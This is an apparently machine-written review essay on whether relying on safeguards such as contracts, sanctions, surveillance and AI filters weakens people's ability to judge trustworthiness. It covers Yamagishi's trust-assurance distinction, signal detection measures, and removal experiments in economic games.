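# Does reliance on external safeguards erode human judgment of AI trustworthiness?

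## Trust, assurance and how accurate judgment is measured

People use contracts, sanctions, audits, licences and certificates to make it less risky to depend on others whose work they cannot fully inspect. Companies and governments now put similar safeguards around artificial intelligence. A safeguard lets a person rely on a builder, a bank or a chatbot without first working out how reliable it is. Psychologists, economists and researchers in human factors (the study of how people work with machines) have asked whether people who lean on safeguards get worse at judging for themselves, and then rely on the wrong partner or machine when a safeguard fails. Relevant experiments on trust between people begin in 1958, and research on people who supervise machines begins in 1983. Researchers in both fields use the word "trust" loosely, so some definitions come before the evidence.

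### Trust and assurance

A homeowner who needs a new roof might hire a builder on reputation, because two neighbours like their roofs and the builder answered her questions frankly. Or she might hire a builder she knows nothing about, under an enforceable contract that holds back a third of the price until an independent inspector passes the work. She expects a sound roof in both cases, but expecting it because of what the builder is like is trust, while expecting it because the builder would otherwise lose money is assurance.

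Toshio Yamagishi and Midori Yamagishi drew the distinction in this form in *Trust and commitment in the United States and Japan* (1994). They describe trust as "a cognitive bias in the evaluation of incomplete information about the (potential) interaction partner", and assurance as "a perception of the incentive structure that leads the interaction partner to act cooperatively". "Bias" is a neutral term here. When the homeowner has too little information to be sure about the builder, trust leads her to interpret it favourably. With assurance, she has to read the contract but hardly has to judge the builder. Toshio Yamagishi later argued that, for this reason, people who live by assurance get little practice at judging strangers.

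Management researchers made nearly the same distinction a year later. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, define trust as the willingness to take a risk on someone else's conduct, expecting them to do something that matters, whether or not one can supervise them. In their example, an employee works smoothly with a colleague only because a powerful manager would punish the colleague for any harm. This would look like trust to an onlooker, but the employee perceives no risk. Mayer and colleagues also distinguish trust from a person's propensity to trust, a stable expectation about people in general that the person holds before learning anything about a particular partner. Researchers measure this propensity with questionnaires, and those in the Yamagishi line of work usually call it general trust.

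Trustworthiness is a property of the builder and doesn't depend on what the homeowner believes. Mayer and colleagues divide it into ability (the builder can lay a roof), benevolence (the builder wishes the customer well, apart from wanting the fee) and integrity (the builder keeps to principles the customer accepts, such as charging only for the slates used). Ability is specific to a domain, so an excellent roofer may be dangerously bad at wiring. Contracts affect some of these qualities more than others. A penalty gives a dishonest builder a reason to behave but doesn't make an unskilled one competent, so the homeowner also wants the inspector.

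Mayer and colleagues wrote about how trustworthy a partner seems. Later authors insist on separating that from how trustworthy the partner is. Among them, Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026), in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, point out that people can trust a system that doesn't deserve it and fail to trust one that does. Schlicker, Baum and colleagues (2025), in *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?*, model how actual trustworthiness leads to perceived trustworthiness. A person cannot observe trustworthiness directly and infers it from cues. The inference is accurate if relevant cues exist and are available, and if the person notices them and uses them properly.

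*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, a study of how people choose among AI advisers, defines trust as a willingness to accept vulnerability and reliance as acting on the advice. People do one without the other often enough for the distinction to matter. A homeowner may rely on a builder she distrusts, for example, if he is the only one in the valley. Everett and colleagues describe a cross-cultural study whose participants reported less trust in AI moral advisers than in human ones, but revised their judgments about equally on the advice of either. The same review covers philosophers who deny that anyone can trust a machine, since it has no good will to count on, and who think people merely rely on AI. Judgment can be measured without settling whether they are right, because reliance is what goes well or badly.

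Calibration is the match between how much someone relies on a system and how reliable the system is. Good judgment also requires discrimination, the ability to tell reliable cases from unreliable ones. Suppose an AI gives right answers 75% of the time, and a user with no discrimination accepts 75% of its answers at random. The user's overall reliance matches the system's reliability, but the user makes the correct decision (accepting a right answer or rejecting a wrong one) in only 62.5% of cases, compared with 75% for someone who accepts everything.

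### The safeguards around AI

The user of an AI system has more protections than the homeowner with a contract and an inspector, but most of them are out of sight. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests. Filters block some model inputs and outputs, monitoring software flags suspicious behaviour, and approval prompts pause an AI agent (a system that takes actions, such as running code or sending mail) until a person clicks yes. Auditors examine systems, certification bodies issue labels, and lawmakers impose duties on developers and on the organisations that use AI.

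Training and certification don't fit neatly under assurance. Training changes the model itself, so it raises trustworthiness, whereas a filter only limits the damage. A certificate can work as a control if nobody may sell the product without one, but it is also information about the product. Schlicker and colleagues count certification labels among the cues people use, and note that one person may judge a system from experience while another relies on the label. A filter can reduce the number of cues available. If it removes nearly every bad answer, the user has few chances to learn what a bad answer looks like.

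The safeguard that the law requires is often a person. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act provides for human oversight of high-risk systems, and *Better together*, a legal analysis of that article, describes overseers who can understand anomalies in a system's output and respond to them. The EU's data protection supervisor, EDPS (2025), warns that adding a person to an automated decision does not by itself improve the outcome. Human oversight depends on the overseer's judgment, so if other safeguards weaken that judgment, they may also make the oversight less effective.

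### Three things "erode" can mean

The claim that safeguards erode judgment may mean that people trust less, check less, or become worse at telling who or what is trustworthy. For example, a homeowner who has hired workers under contract for ten years and then moves to a place where no court will enforce a contract might show any of these changes.

She may have come to believe that builders behave well only when someone makes them, and so expect little of any builder who works without a contract. That would be a loss of trust, but her view could be accurate if the local builders do behave that way.

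She may have stopped phoning former customers and climbing the ladder to look. Checking less was a sensible way to save time while the contract held. It does harm if she still checks less after the contract ends, but she can start checking again at any time.

Or she may phone, climb up, look straight at a badly sealed chimney and miss the fault, though ten years earlier she would have spotted it from the garden. This is the only case in which she has lost an ability, and no reminder or change of attitude will bring it back quickly.

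Researchers who study contracts and surveillance mostly ask whether people trust too little once the controls are removed, while those who study automation mostly ask whether people accept too much from a machine that usually works. Either shift can happen to someone who still tells good from bad as well as before, so a trust questionnaire or a count of how often people accept advice cannot show whether they have lost that ability. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) make a related complaint that researchers studying AI advice use "appropriate trust" and "appropriate reliance" interchangeably. By appropriate reliance they mean that people can tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. From 729 search results, they kept 22 studies that objectively measured appropriate reliance or its failures. By their count, the interventions in those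 studies improved it in seven cases, worsened it in five and had no clear effect in six.

### Separating ability from willingness

Signal detection theory is the standard tool for separating how well a person distinguishes two states of the world from how readily that person says yes. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science (OECS) describes its use in judgments of whether a faint stimulus was present, whether a test result indicates disease, and whether a defendant is guilty. In each case, someone must answer yes or no on imperfect evidence, and the share of correct answers depends on both factors.

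Applied to AI advice, the theory runs as follows. Each answer leaves the user with some impression of soundness. Right answers leave a stronger impression on average, but the impressions vary, so some wrong answers look better than some right ones. The user accepts whatever looks sounder than a certain threshold. Two observable rates follow from this. The hit rate, H, is the share of right answers that the user accepts. The false-alarm rate, F, is the share of wrong answers that the user accepts. From them come the two quantities of interest:

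d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a percentage into a distance on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations, so z(50%) is 0 and z(90%) is about 1.28. The first quantity, d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the average impressions left by right and wrong answers. A d′ of zero means the user is guessing. The second quantity, the criterion c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between those averages. A negative c means the user leans towards accepting. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) sets out the calculations for psychologists, and *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) applies the same two formulas to language models that must decide when to act.

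The table shows a hypothetical user who accepts 90% of an AI's right answers and 50% of its wrong ones, and two ways that user might change after a year of using an AI with good safeguards. The last two columns give the share of the user's decisions that would be correct while the safeguards keep the AI right 95% of the time, and after they fail and the AI is right only half the time.

| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ | c | Correct decisions, AI right 95% | Correct decisions, AI right 50% |
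|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 90% | 50% | 1.28 | −0.64 | 88% | 70% |
| More accepting | 98% | 78% | 1.28 | −1.41 | 94% | 60% |
| Less able | 90% | 80% | 0.44 | −1.06 | 86.5% | 55% |

The user who has become more accepting has the same d′ as at the start, and only the criterion has changed. The less able user's d′ has fallen to about a third of its original value. This user's criterion has also changed, as it must when false alarms rise and hits stay the same, but no change in criterion could cause the fall in d′.

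A researcher who counted only the wrong answers users accepted would find rates of 78% and 80%, and would call the two changes the same. But they differ in what the user can do about them. Once told that the filters are down, the more accepting user can become stricter and return to accepting 90% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones. If the less able user becomes strict enough to reject half the wrong answers again, they will accept only about 67% of the right ones.

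The accuracy columns show why a shift of criterion is easy to miss, or even to welcome. While the AI is nearly always right, users do better by accepting more of its output. If the safeguard fails and they keep accepting at the same rate, the consequences can be serious, even though users have not lost the ability to tell good output from bad.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that produced something close to a pure shift of criterion. In it, 240 people with experience of buying or evaluating used cars judged whether asking prices were reasonable, with advice from an AI that was right in exactly 75% of cases. Three car experts had settled the right answers beforehand. Some participants, chosen at random, saw only the AI's verdict. Others also saw its separate verdicts based on the photographs alone and the specifications alone, each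 with an explanation. The fuller display raised correct decisions from 61.8% to 66.9%. Participants who saw it followed correct advice more often (77.4% against 67.8%) but overrode wrong advice less often (35.4% against 43.8%). Those pooled rates give a d′, which measures how well participants told right advice from wrong, of about 0.31 with the plain display and 0.38 with the fuller one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The criterion, c, went from about −0.31 to −0.56, meaning that participants were more inclined to agree with the AI, and they scored better because it was usually right. The study provides little evidence about erosion, since the display is not a safeguard like a contract or a filter, but it does show that accuracy can be a misleading measure of discernment.

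Willingness to take advice can also be too low. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) reanalysed ten datasets with more than 41,000 decisions, on tasks from skin cancer diagnosis to spotting deepfakes. They looked only at cases where a person's initial judgment differed from the AI's. People switched to the AI's answer only 34% of the time when it was right, and kept their own 80% of the time when it was wrong. These rates give a d′ of about 0.43 and a positive c, which indicates reluctance to take advice. They should not be compared with the used-car figures, because they exclude cases where the person and the AI agreed from the start. Berger and colleagues conclude that people are too poor at telling good advice from bad and also take too little of it. Explanations from the AI did not consistently improve d′.

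The formulas for d′ and c assume that impressions of right and wrong answers vary equally. They break down for a user who accepts everything, because z(100%) is infinite, and users behind a very good safeguard might accept nearly everything. Researchers also differ over what to call a hit. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) treats oversight as the detection of inaccurate and unfair outputs. If catching a bad output counts as the hit, c changes sign while d′ stays the same.

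d′ depends on the evidence a person takes in, which is the most serious difficulty in using it to study erosion. Someone who stops opening the source documents will confuse right and wrong answers more often, so their d′ will fall, though their skill may be intact. A low d′ therefore indicates lost ability only if the person looked as carefully as the people they are compared with.

### What a decisive experiment needs

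Finding out whether a safeguard weakens judgment would require a removal experiment, which introduces a safeguard, withdraws it and compares the result with a group that never had it. Researchers would need to assign people to the groups at random, because otherwise poor judgment among heavy users of a safeguard might only mean that poor judges seek out safeguards. They would need to withdraw the safeguard because, while it is in place, nobody can separate the person's judgment from the protection. Both groups would then face the same cases, so that the group without the safeguard shows the effects of ordinary practice and fatigue. Each case would also need a known right answer, whether it is a single chatbot reply, a whole AI system or a partner in a game played for money. Mishra and colleagues used random assignment and cases with known answers, but they did not withdraw a safeguard.

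If nobody tells participants that the safeguard is gone, they may keep accepting answers at the old rate, and the experiment then measures habit, or perhaps a reasonable but outdated belief. To test ability, researchers should announce the removal, pay for correct decisions and record what each person inspects. Participants must also see plenty of wrong answers. In the used-car experiment, each participant saw about four pieces of wrong advice, enough to compare groups of 60 people but far too few to estimate any one person's d′. Participants who were beginners when they got the safeguard may never have had the skill they seem to have lost. A test before the safeguard is introduced would let researchers tell these beginners apart from people whose judgment faded.

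## Experiments that impose surveillance, contracts or sanctions and then remove them, 1958 to 2023

In 1958 the psychologist Lloyd Strickland asked people to play a supervisor with two fictitious subordinates. The subordinates did similar work with similar results, but the supervisor had watched one of them more than the other. Participants put more trust in the subordinate they had watched less, according to *How Monitoring Influences Trust* (Schweitzer, Ho and Zhang, 2018). A supervisor could attribute the closely watched worker's good results to the monitoring, but had no such explanation for the other's.

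Strickland compared more surveillance with less and had no group without surveillance, so this was not yet a removal experiment. Because the subordinates were fictitious, no supervisor could be right or wrong about them. Later researchers, using live partners and real money, also studied whether people learn less about someone whose good behaviour they have already secured.

Sociologists had long suspected that trust develops more readily without binding agreements. Molm, Takahashi and Peterson (2000), in *Risk and trust in social exchange*, tested this by comparing two forms of exchange. In negotiated exchange, two people bargain over terms and the agreement binds them. In reciprocal exchange, each does things for the other without any agreement, as neighbours do when they lend each other tools, and either can take without giving back. Participants trusted their partners more and felt more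 attached to them after reciprocal exchange than after negotiated exchange. A partner's trustworthy behaviour also raised trust more in reciprocal exchange, possibly because a binding agreement makes good behaviour less informative. Molm and colleagues did not study what happens when a binding agreement ends.

Deepak Malhotra and Keith Murnighan published an experiment in 2002 in which some participants had a binding contract that was later removed. Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Doing Away with Lawyers* describes the game. One player has $8 and can either keep it, leaving the other player with nothing, or hand it over, which triples it to $24. The second player then either splits the money equally, $12 each, or keeps $20 and returns $4. On average, the first player gains by handing over the $8 if the chance of an equal split is above 50%. Some participants heard that their partner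 had opted for a binding contract and then, after two of the four rounds, that the partner had rejected it. Others played all four rounds without a contract.

While the contract was in force, everyone handed over the money. After it was removed, only about 40% did. Players who never had a contract began at about 86% and were no less willing in the third round. Malhotra and Murnighan concluded that binding contracts had "kept interacting parties from seeing each other's cooperative behaviors as indicative of trustworthiness". They suggested non-binding contracts, such as informal promises, as a remedy. A promise makes clear what each side expects, and because nobody can enforce it, keeping it is still some evidence of trustworthiness.

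### Why good behaviour under a contract teaches so little

Psychologists explain these results by attribution, the process by which people decide what caused someone's behaviour. People tend to give less weight to one possible cause when another is obvious, which is known as discounting. If a contract would have punished a partner for splitting the money unfairly, an observer can explain a fair split without assuming the partner has good character.

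The reasoning can be put as a calculation. Suppose a player thinks a partner is as likely to be trustworthy as not, so that the odds are 1 to 1. Suppose also that, with nothing to force them, trustworthy partners cooperate 90% of the time and other partners 30%. When the partner cooperates, the player should revise the odds like this:

new odds = old odds × (cooperation rate of trustworthy partners ÷ cooperation rate of others)

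Trustworthy partners cooperate 90% of the time and others 30%, so one cooperative act triples the odds that a partner is trustworthy. A player who starts at even odds moves to 3 to 1, or 75%, after one cooperative act and to 9 to 1, or 90%, after two. A betrayal shifts the odds more, because trustworthy partners betray 10% of the time and others 70%. A single betrayal would take the player from even odds to 1 to 7, or 12.5%.

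If a contract carries a penalty so heavy that both kinds of partner cooperate 98% of the time, the ratio is 1, and the odds stay at 1 to 1 however many times the partner cooperates. A weaker contract only slows learning. If untrustworthy partners cooperate 80% of the time under the contract and trustworthy ones still cooperate 90% of the time, eight cooperative acts in a row raise the player's estimate that the partner is trustworthy to about 72%, slightly less than a single act would without a contract.

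A player who stays at 50% under the strict contract is reasoning correctly. The contract has withheld evidence, and the player's ability to use evidence may be as good as ever. The calculation also explains why people coming off a contract would trust a partner less than people who never had one. After two cooperative rounds without a contract, the player should put the chance of cooperation in the next round at 84%. With a strict contract, the player should expect 60% once it ends, which is what both players expected at the outset. (Each figure averages the 90% and the 30%, weighted by how likely the player thinks each kind of partner is.)

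But the calculation can't explain any fall below the starting level, and Malhotra and Murnighan found a large one. A 60% chance of a fair split is enough to make handing over the $8 worthwhile. About 86% of players were willing to hand it over at the start with no contract, but only about 40% did so after a contract was removed. The players who lost a contract must also have concluded something about the partner or about people in general.

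In that game they had a good reason to, because the partner had rejected the contract. If trustworthy partners would reject a contract 20% of the time and others 60%, the rejection moves the odds that the partner is trustworthy from even to 3 to 1 against. The chance of a fair split falls to 45%, and it makes sense to keep the $8. These percentages are only illustrative, but they show that the collapse of trust could have been good judgment about the partner.

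In most later experiments, the researchers imposed and withdrew the safeguard themselves, so participants couldn't infer anything from a partner's choice. Explaining a fall in trust below its starting level therefore requires a different assumption. Participants might treat the control as a sign of bad character, reasoning that nobody sets up fines for people who don't need them, and so begin from odds worse than even. Or they might see someone shirk despite a penalty. If 2% of trustworthy people and 10% of others would do that, one such act lowers the odds that the person is trustworthy from even to 1 to 5, a probability of about 17%.

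Control may also change the person under it. Abraham and Krcal (2026), in *(De)motivational effects of feeling (dis)trusted*, ran an experiment in which a manager's earnings depended on two workers, one with more responsibility than the other. Either the manager or a random device chose who got the smaller share, which made no difference to anyone's wages. Workers with the smaller share still put in less effort when the manager had chosen them for it. Learning that the manager trusted them more had a positive effect, but a smaller and less robust one. A smaller share of responsibility is a milder signal of distrust than a camera or a penalty clause, but if workers respond to those in the same way, a manager is right to expect less of them afterwards.

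### Fines and bonuses in groups

Many of the later experiments used a public goods game. In a typical version, four people each get 10 points a round and decide how many to put into a common pot. The experimenter doubles the pot and divides it equally among them. Each point a player contributes gives the group a net gain of one point but returns only half a point to that player. Everyone does well if all contribute, but each player does even better by keeping their points while the others contribute.

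Mulder, van Daele and colleagues (2006), in *Undermining trust and cooperation*, developed the "Removing The Sanction" paradigm, in which a sanction on non-cooperators is imposed and then removed. In three experiments, participants who had played under the sanction had less trust that the others were internally motivated to cooperate. The sanction also reduced cooperation where trust had initially been high.

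Chen, Pillutla and Yao (2009), in *Unintended Consequences of Cooperation Inducing and Maintaining Mechanisms in Public Goods Dilemmas*, point out that Mulder and colleagues gave their participants no feedback on what other people contributed. This matters for the attribution account because participants who had a sanction saw no behaviour to discount, so they cannot have lost trust by misreading what their partners did. They must have either inferred from the sanction itself that people act out of self-interest or imagined how others would behave under it.

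An earlier study, *The effect of feedback on support for a sanctioning system* (Mulder, van Dijk and colleagues, 2005), found something similar about support for sanctions. People without a sanctioning system were reluctant to install one unless they had learned that their group was doing badly. People who already had one supported it strongly whether they heard that the group was doing well or badly. Having a sanction also made people more pessimistic about what the group could achieve. Mulder and colleagues concluded that installing a sanction may be hard to reverse, because having one makes people feel that the group needs it. The finding that support no longer depended on how the group was doing is closer to a change in judgment than most of this research comes. But it concerns the value of a safeguard, and participants did not have to tell good partners from bad.

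Chen and colleagues expected sanctions to do more damage if participants could see one another's contributions, since some people would hold back even under a sanction. In their first experiment, 160 students in Hong Kong played in groups of four. For five rounds, some groups played under a rule that took six points from anyone who contributed fewer than five, and others under a rule that gave six extra points to the highest contributor. These groups then played five more rounds without the rule, while control groups played all ten rounds without one. In the last five rounds, contributions averaged 3.86 points out of 10 in the sanctioned groups and 5.34 in the control groups. This is the clearest case in the literature of a sanction leaving a group less cooperative than it would otherwise have been.

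The effect did not recur in Chen and colleagues' second experiment, with 128 students in the United States. The students imagined translating web pages from home and decided how many of ten hours a day to give to a shared project. They played one "week" with no intervention and a second with a fine, a bonus or an emailed appeal from a supervisor. In the third week the fines and bonuses stopped, and the previously sanctioned groups gave 3.07 hours a day, compared with 3.03 in the control groups. Chen and colleagues also compared the sanctioned groups with their own first week, when they had given 4.45 hours, and counted the drop as support for their hypothesis. But the control groups, which had never faced sanctions, had dropped further, from 4.89 hours. Without them, the ordinary decline of cooperation over a long game would have looked like harm from the sanctions.

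Groups that received the emailed appeal, which stressed the importance of group work, did better and were still giving 5.01 hours a day in the last week. With only eight such groups, their advantage over the control groups was only marginally significant (p < 0.10), and they had given a little more from the start.

After the second week, Chen and colleagues measured trust with a questionnaire, using items such as whether participants could trust the others to contribute their share. Sanctioned participants averaged 2.98 on its seven-point scale, about a third of a point below the 3.34 averaged by participants with no intervention. Participants who got the appeal averaged 3.72. The published test compares the sanctioned groups with the other two combined, so part of the difference comes from higher trust among people who received the appeal.

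Mizuno and Shimizu (2023) tested whether punishment alone leaves cooperation lower after it ends. In an earlier experiment, groups had played five rounds without punishment, five with it and five without it again, and the researchers had found no lasting harm to cooperation. They suspected that the opening rounds had prevented it, because participants had seen one another cooperate voluntarily and so had reason to expect cooperation after the punishment ended. This time they dropped the opening rounds, preregistered their prediction that harm would appear, and recruited 200 students in Japan. Players had 20 points a round, and during the first five rounds anyone who contributed fewer than 10 lost 12 points, after which the punishment ended.

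Previously punished groups contributed 7.67 points on average in the last five rounds, compared with 5.72 for groups with no punishment. This difference was the opposite of the one predicted and could be due to chance (p = 0.130). The 95% confidence interval for the effect runs from about −0.1 to 0.8 standard deviations, so the data suggest that any harm was very small. Mizuno and Shimizu had planned their sample with the much larger effect from Hong Kong in mind, which they put at 1.12 standard deviations.

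The table converts the contributions in these three experiments to shares of what each player could have given.

| Experiment | Under the sanction | After its removal | Never sanctioned, in the same final rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, Hong Kong | 56% | 39% | 53% |
| Chen and colleagues, United States | 60% | 31% | 30% |
| Mizuno and Shimizu, Japan | 71% | 38% | 29% |

After sanctions were removed, the sanctioned groups contributed similar amounts in all three experiments, between 31% and 39% of their points. The control groups' contributions varied far more. The harm found in Hong Kong depends heavily on its control groups, which kept contributing over half their points, while contributions fell in the control groups of the other two experiments. Mizuno and Shimizu note this and suggest that harm may appear only where people cooperate a good deal without sanctions. That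 would fit the finding of Mulder and colleagues that sanctions reduced cooperation when trust was initially high. Mizuno and Shimizu also suggest that people may learn a norm from punishment that persists after it ends and offsets the loss of trust.

The exact rules may also matter. In Japan, players had to contribute ten points to escape the penalty, and they contributed an average of 14.12 under punishment. The fine cannot explain the extra four points, so other players could reasonably attribute them to goodwill. In Hong Kong, five points were enough, and the sanctioned groups (including those playing for a bonus) averaged 5.55, so participants saw little cooperation beyond what the rules made worthwhile. None of the researchers tested this, but the calculation above implies that a minimum requirement makes doing the minimum uninformative without changing how informative it is to do more.

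### Reputation in place of penalties

Contracts and fines directly change what a partner stands to lose. A public reputation puts pressure on a partner indirectly, by letting strangers see how that partner has behaved. Kuwabara (2015), in *Do Reputation Systems Undermine Trust?*, compared the two in an online market with simulated partners.

In the first study, 101 students played clients who could hire "agents" for up to ten hours and spent one point for each hour. An hour of good service returned three points and an hour of bad service half a point, so clients gained points on average if the chance of good service was better than one in five. Kuwabara randomly assigned clients to one of four markets. The first had no enforcement. In the second, every transaction came with a contract that gave a 90% chance of a ten-point penalty for bad service. In the third, clients dealt with the same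 agent throughout. In the fourth, each agent had a score based on past ratings, to which clients added their own. After eight rounds, clients learned that their market had no new agents and that they would move to a different market, which had no enforcement. They played three rounds there with strangers.

With no enforcement, clients bought between three and four hours a round. With contracts, they bought nearly the full ten from the start. But after moving to the unenforced market, former contract clients bought the least, and significantly less than clients who had never had enforcement. They also bought less than those clients had in their first three rounds, when the market was new to them too. A partner's rejection cannot explain this fall below the starting level. Clients who had dealt with a fixed agent ended up no different from those who had never had enforcement, while clients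 from the reputation market bought about 1.6 hours more.

Kuwabara considered whether this was only a contrast effect, since strangers without a contract might feel unusually risky to someone who has just had near-total protection. In a second study he cut the chance of the contract penalty to 50%, so that contract clients hired at the same rate as reputation clients while enforcement lasted. After it ended, the reputation clients still hired more. On a general trust questionnaire a day or two later, participants from the contract market averaged 4.10 on a seven-point scale and those from the reputation market 5.01. That gap could mean that contracts lowered general trust, that reputations raised it, or both. Matching contracts with reputations also doesn't rule out contrast as part of the reason contract clients in the first study fell below people with no enforcement.

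Reputation's advantage has two possible explanations. Clients may have learned that strangers are often honest, because a score puts only mild pressure on an agent and honest service is still some evidence of character. Or they may have come to see themselves as trusting people after repeatedly hiring strangers with no penalty clause, and acted that way in the next market. Kuwabara favours the second explanation, self-perception. In a third study, he asked eBay users to report their feedback scores and think about how they had earned them, either before or after a trust game played for money. Those who recalled their scores first were more trusting and more trustworthy. If he is right, the contract clients came to see themselves as less trusting, and their ability to judge strangers had little to do with the result.

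Kuwabara also tested the other side of the market, with 83 students as agents who chose how much good service to give. Enforcement ended after 20 rounds. Agents who had worked under contracts then gave somewhat less good service than agents who had never had any enforcement, although the difference fell just short of significance (p = 0.078). Clients' wariness of people coming off contracts may therefore be justified. Agents from the reputation market behaved better than agents without enforcement did in the same late rounds, but no better than the agents without enforcement had in their first three rounds. Kuwabara cautiously suggests that a reputation system may not raise trustworthiness but can keep it from falling.

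### Evidence that institutions and trust grow together

In *Do Formal Contracts and Relational Governance Function as Substitutes or Complements?* (2002), Laura Poppo and Todd Zenger examined whether contracts and relational governance, meaning cooperation that rests on trust and shared expectations, displace each other. They studied companies that bought information services and found that the two were complements, since managers who wrote more customised contracts also relied more on relational governance. *Empirical research shows contracts form the basis for trust in business relationships*, an article from Zenger's university, WashU, presents the result as a challenge to assumptions in social science.

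Surveys of firms cannot establish whether contracts affect trust or trust affects contracts. Two companies that already trust each other may take on more ambitious projects, which need longer contracts. The surveys also don't show whether trust would survive without the contract, because the contract is never removed. Lumineau (2017), in *How Contracts Influence Trust and Distrust*, reviews a long debate between scholars who think contracts crowd out trust and those who think they support it. Imbert, in *Contractual Effects on Trust in Interorganizational Relationships*, finds that many uncertainties remain, and separates research only on whether a contract exists from more recent work on what it contains.

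The contents of the contracts probably explain much of the disagreement. Some clauses threaten a partner with a penalty, while others coordinate the work by setting out who delivers what and when, and who must hear about a delay. In the calculation, a penalty makes good and bad partners behave more alike, so their behaviour becomes less informative. A delivery schedule can do the opposite, because a competent supplier will keep to it more often than an incompetent one, and the customer can see at once whether the supplier has done so. The contracts in the laboratory games consisted almost entirely of penalties, so we can learn little from them about a hundred-page agreement that is mostly a plan of work.

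Plenty of evidence also shows that sanctions work while they last. Balliet, Mulder and Van Lange (2011), in *Reward, Punishment, and Cooperation*, pooled 187 estimates from experiments on social dilemmas and found that rewards and punishments both increase cooperation. Their analysis mostly covers behaviour with the incentive in place, so it offers little evidence about what happens after removal. Anyone deciding whether to introduce a sanction has to weigh a well-established benefit against a harm to later cooperation that appears in some experiments but not others.

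Good institutions can leave better habits behind. In *Habits of Virtue*, Peysakhovich and Rand (2016) had participants play repeated games in which cooperation was either profitable, because the same two players were likely to meet again, or barely profitable. Everyone then played single games with strangers, where nobody could retaliate. Participants from the cooperative environment gave more to strangers and trusted them more. Unlike a fine, this institution worked through the players' own responses to each other. Kuwabara's fixed-agent market was very similar, but its clients ended up no more trusting than people who had never had enforcement, so the benefit is not certain. Still, given Peysakhovich and Rand's result, we cannot assume that people who have relied on an institution will think worse of strangers when they leave it.

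### How much people trust and how accurately they judge

Kuwabara comes close to claiming that safeguards erode judgment. He writes that once enforcement ends, people realise they have not learned to trust each other or to identify who is trustworthy. Under a contract it is hard to tell who is trustworthy and there is little need to, so people may deal with strangers too readily and without due diligence. Enforcement might even increase the number of dishonest sellers by keeping some in business whom wary buyers would have driven out, much as critics of deposit insurance have said of banks. Buyers would then face more dishonest sellers when they had the least practice at spotting them.

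Kuwabara's experiments do not test any of this, because every simulated agent gave good service in every round and clients had no bad agents to reject. In signal detection terms, he could count hits, but the false-alarm rate, and therefore d′, was undefined. The best choice was always to hire for the full ten hours. By that standard the former contract clients made the worst decisions of any group, but the same caution would have produced the best decisions if every agent had been dishonest.

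The other experiments share this limitation. Strickland's workers were fictitious. Malhotra and Murnighan counted how often people handed over the money, and Mulder and colleagues asked how much people trusted their group. In a public goods game, players give to the group as a whole and can't favour its honest members, so their contributions don't show how well they judge character. Researchers could still compare what players expect of their group with what the group then does. Mizuno and Shimizu asked participants for such forecasts before each half of the game, but their published analysis was about contributions and considered only the opening forecasts, as a possible statistical control. It remains unknown whether previously punished players forecast less accurately than the others or only predicted lower contributions.

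The experiments by Schweitzer and colleagues are the main exception. In their first study, 80 pairs played a trust game for at least ten rounds. One player, the truster, could pass up to five points, which were quadrupled, and the partner decided how much to return. In watched rounds the truster saw immediately what the partner had returned, and in the other rounds only after the whole experiment ended. In about half the pairs, both players knew before moving whether the round would be watched. This gave trusters an excellent cue, because partners returned more than they had received in 88% of the watched rounds and only 35% of the unwatched ones.

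The trusters hardly adjusted to whether a round was watched. They passed points in 94% of watched rounds and 83% of unwatched ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. Twenty-nine of the 42 trusters passed points in every round, although 30 of their 42 partners cooperated less when nobody was watching. Passing points earned a return of more than 80% in watched rounds. The average return in unwatched rounds was below zero, though the estimates were too imprecise to rule out a small profit. All the players came from the same pool of volunteers, so people who would have exploited unwatched rounds as partners apparently didn't expect others to do the same.

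Some trusters may have passed something in unwatched rounds only to avoid retaliation, since passing nothing signals distrust. To separate this strategy from misjudgment, Schweitzer and colleagues ran a second study with 102 participants in Singapore and asked trusters to predict what their partners would do. Trusters treated supervised behaviour as evidence of character. Each cooperative act they saw in a watched round made them about six percentage points more likely to make an optimistic forecast about unwatched rounds.

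This is the reverse of what the attribution account predicts. Strickland's supervisors gave a worker too little credit for good results under surveillance, and these trusters gave their partners too much. Surveillance may have been more conspicuous in Strickland's study because participants had two workers who differed mainly in how closely someone had watched them, whereas a truster in the later experiments saw a run of good results from one partner and had no unwatched partner for comparison. People who depend on a safeguard in ordinary life are usually in the truster's position. If they make the same mistake, they will be too trusting when the safeguard fails, although the experiments with contracts and fines suggest they would be too suspicious.

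Schweitzer and colleagues found that people misjudged their partners under a partial safeguard. But every truster had at least some monitored rounds, so the experiment can't show whether the safeguard had made them worse judges than they were before. No experiment from Strickland's to Mizuno and Shimizu's compared how well people with and without a history of safeguards could tell honest new partners from dishonest ones.

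## Whether people used to assurance read others worse: Yamagishi's theory and its tests, 1994 to 2024

Toshio Yamagishi, the social psychologist who distinguished trust from assurance, theorized that people who rely on assurance would judge strangers less accurately. For almost thirty years, psychologists have tested one part of his theory, the claim that people who trust strangers more also judge them better. Several experiments supported it, others did not, and in 2024 a registered replication of one of the strongest results found no relation between trust and accuracy.

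### How assurance could keep people from learning

Yamagishi's argument is about long relationships more than written contracts. A shopkeeper who has bought from the same supplier for twenty years can expect fair dealing whatever sort of person he is, because if he cheated her he would lose her custom and everyone they both know would hear about it. She doesn't need to judge his character, and she seldom deals with strangers, so she gets little practice at telling which people are honest. When a stranger offers her cheaper stock, she either guesses whether to trust him, and is often wrong, or turns the offer down because she knows she would be guessing. Either way, she has a reason to stay with her supplier, and so she gets no more practice than before.

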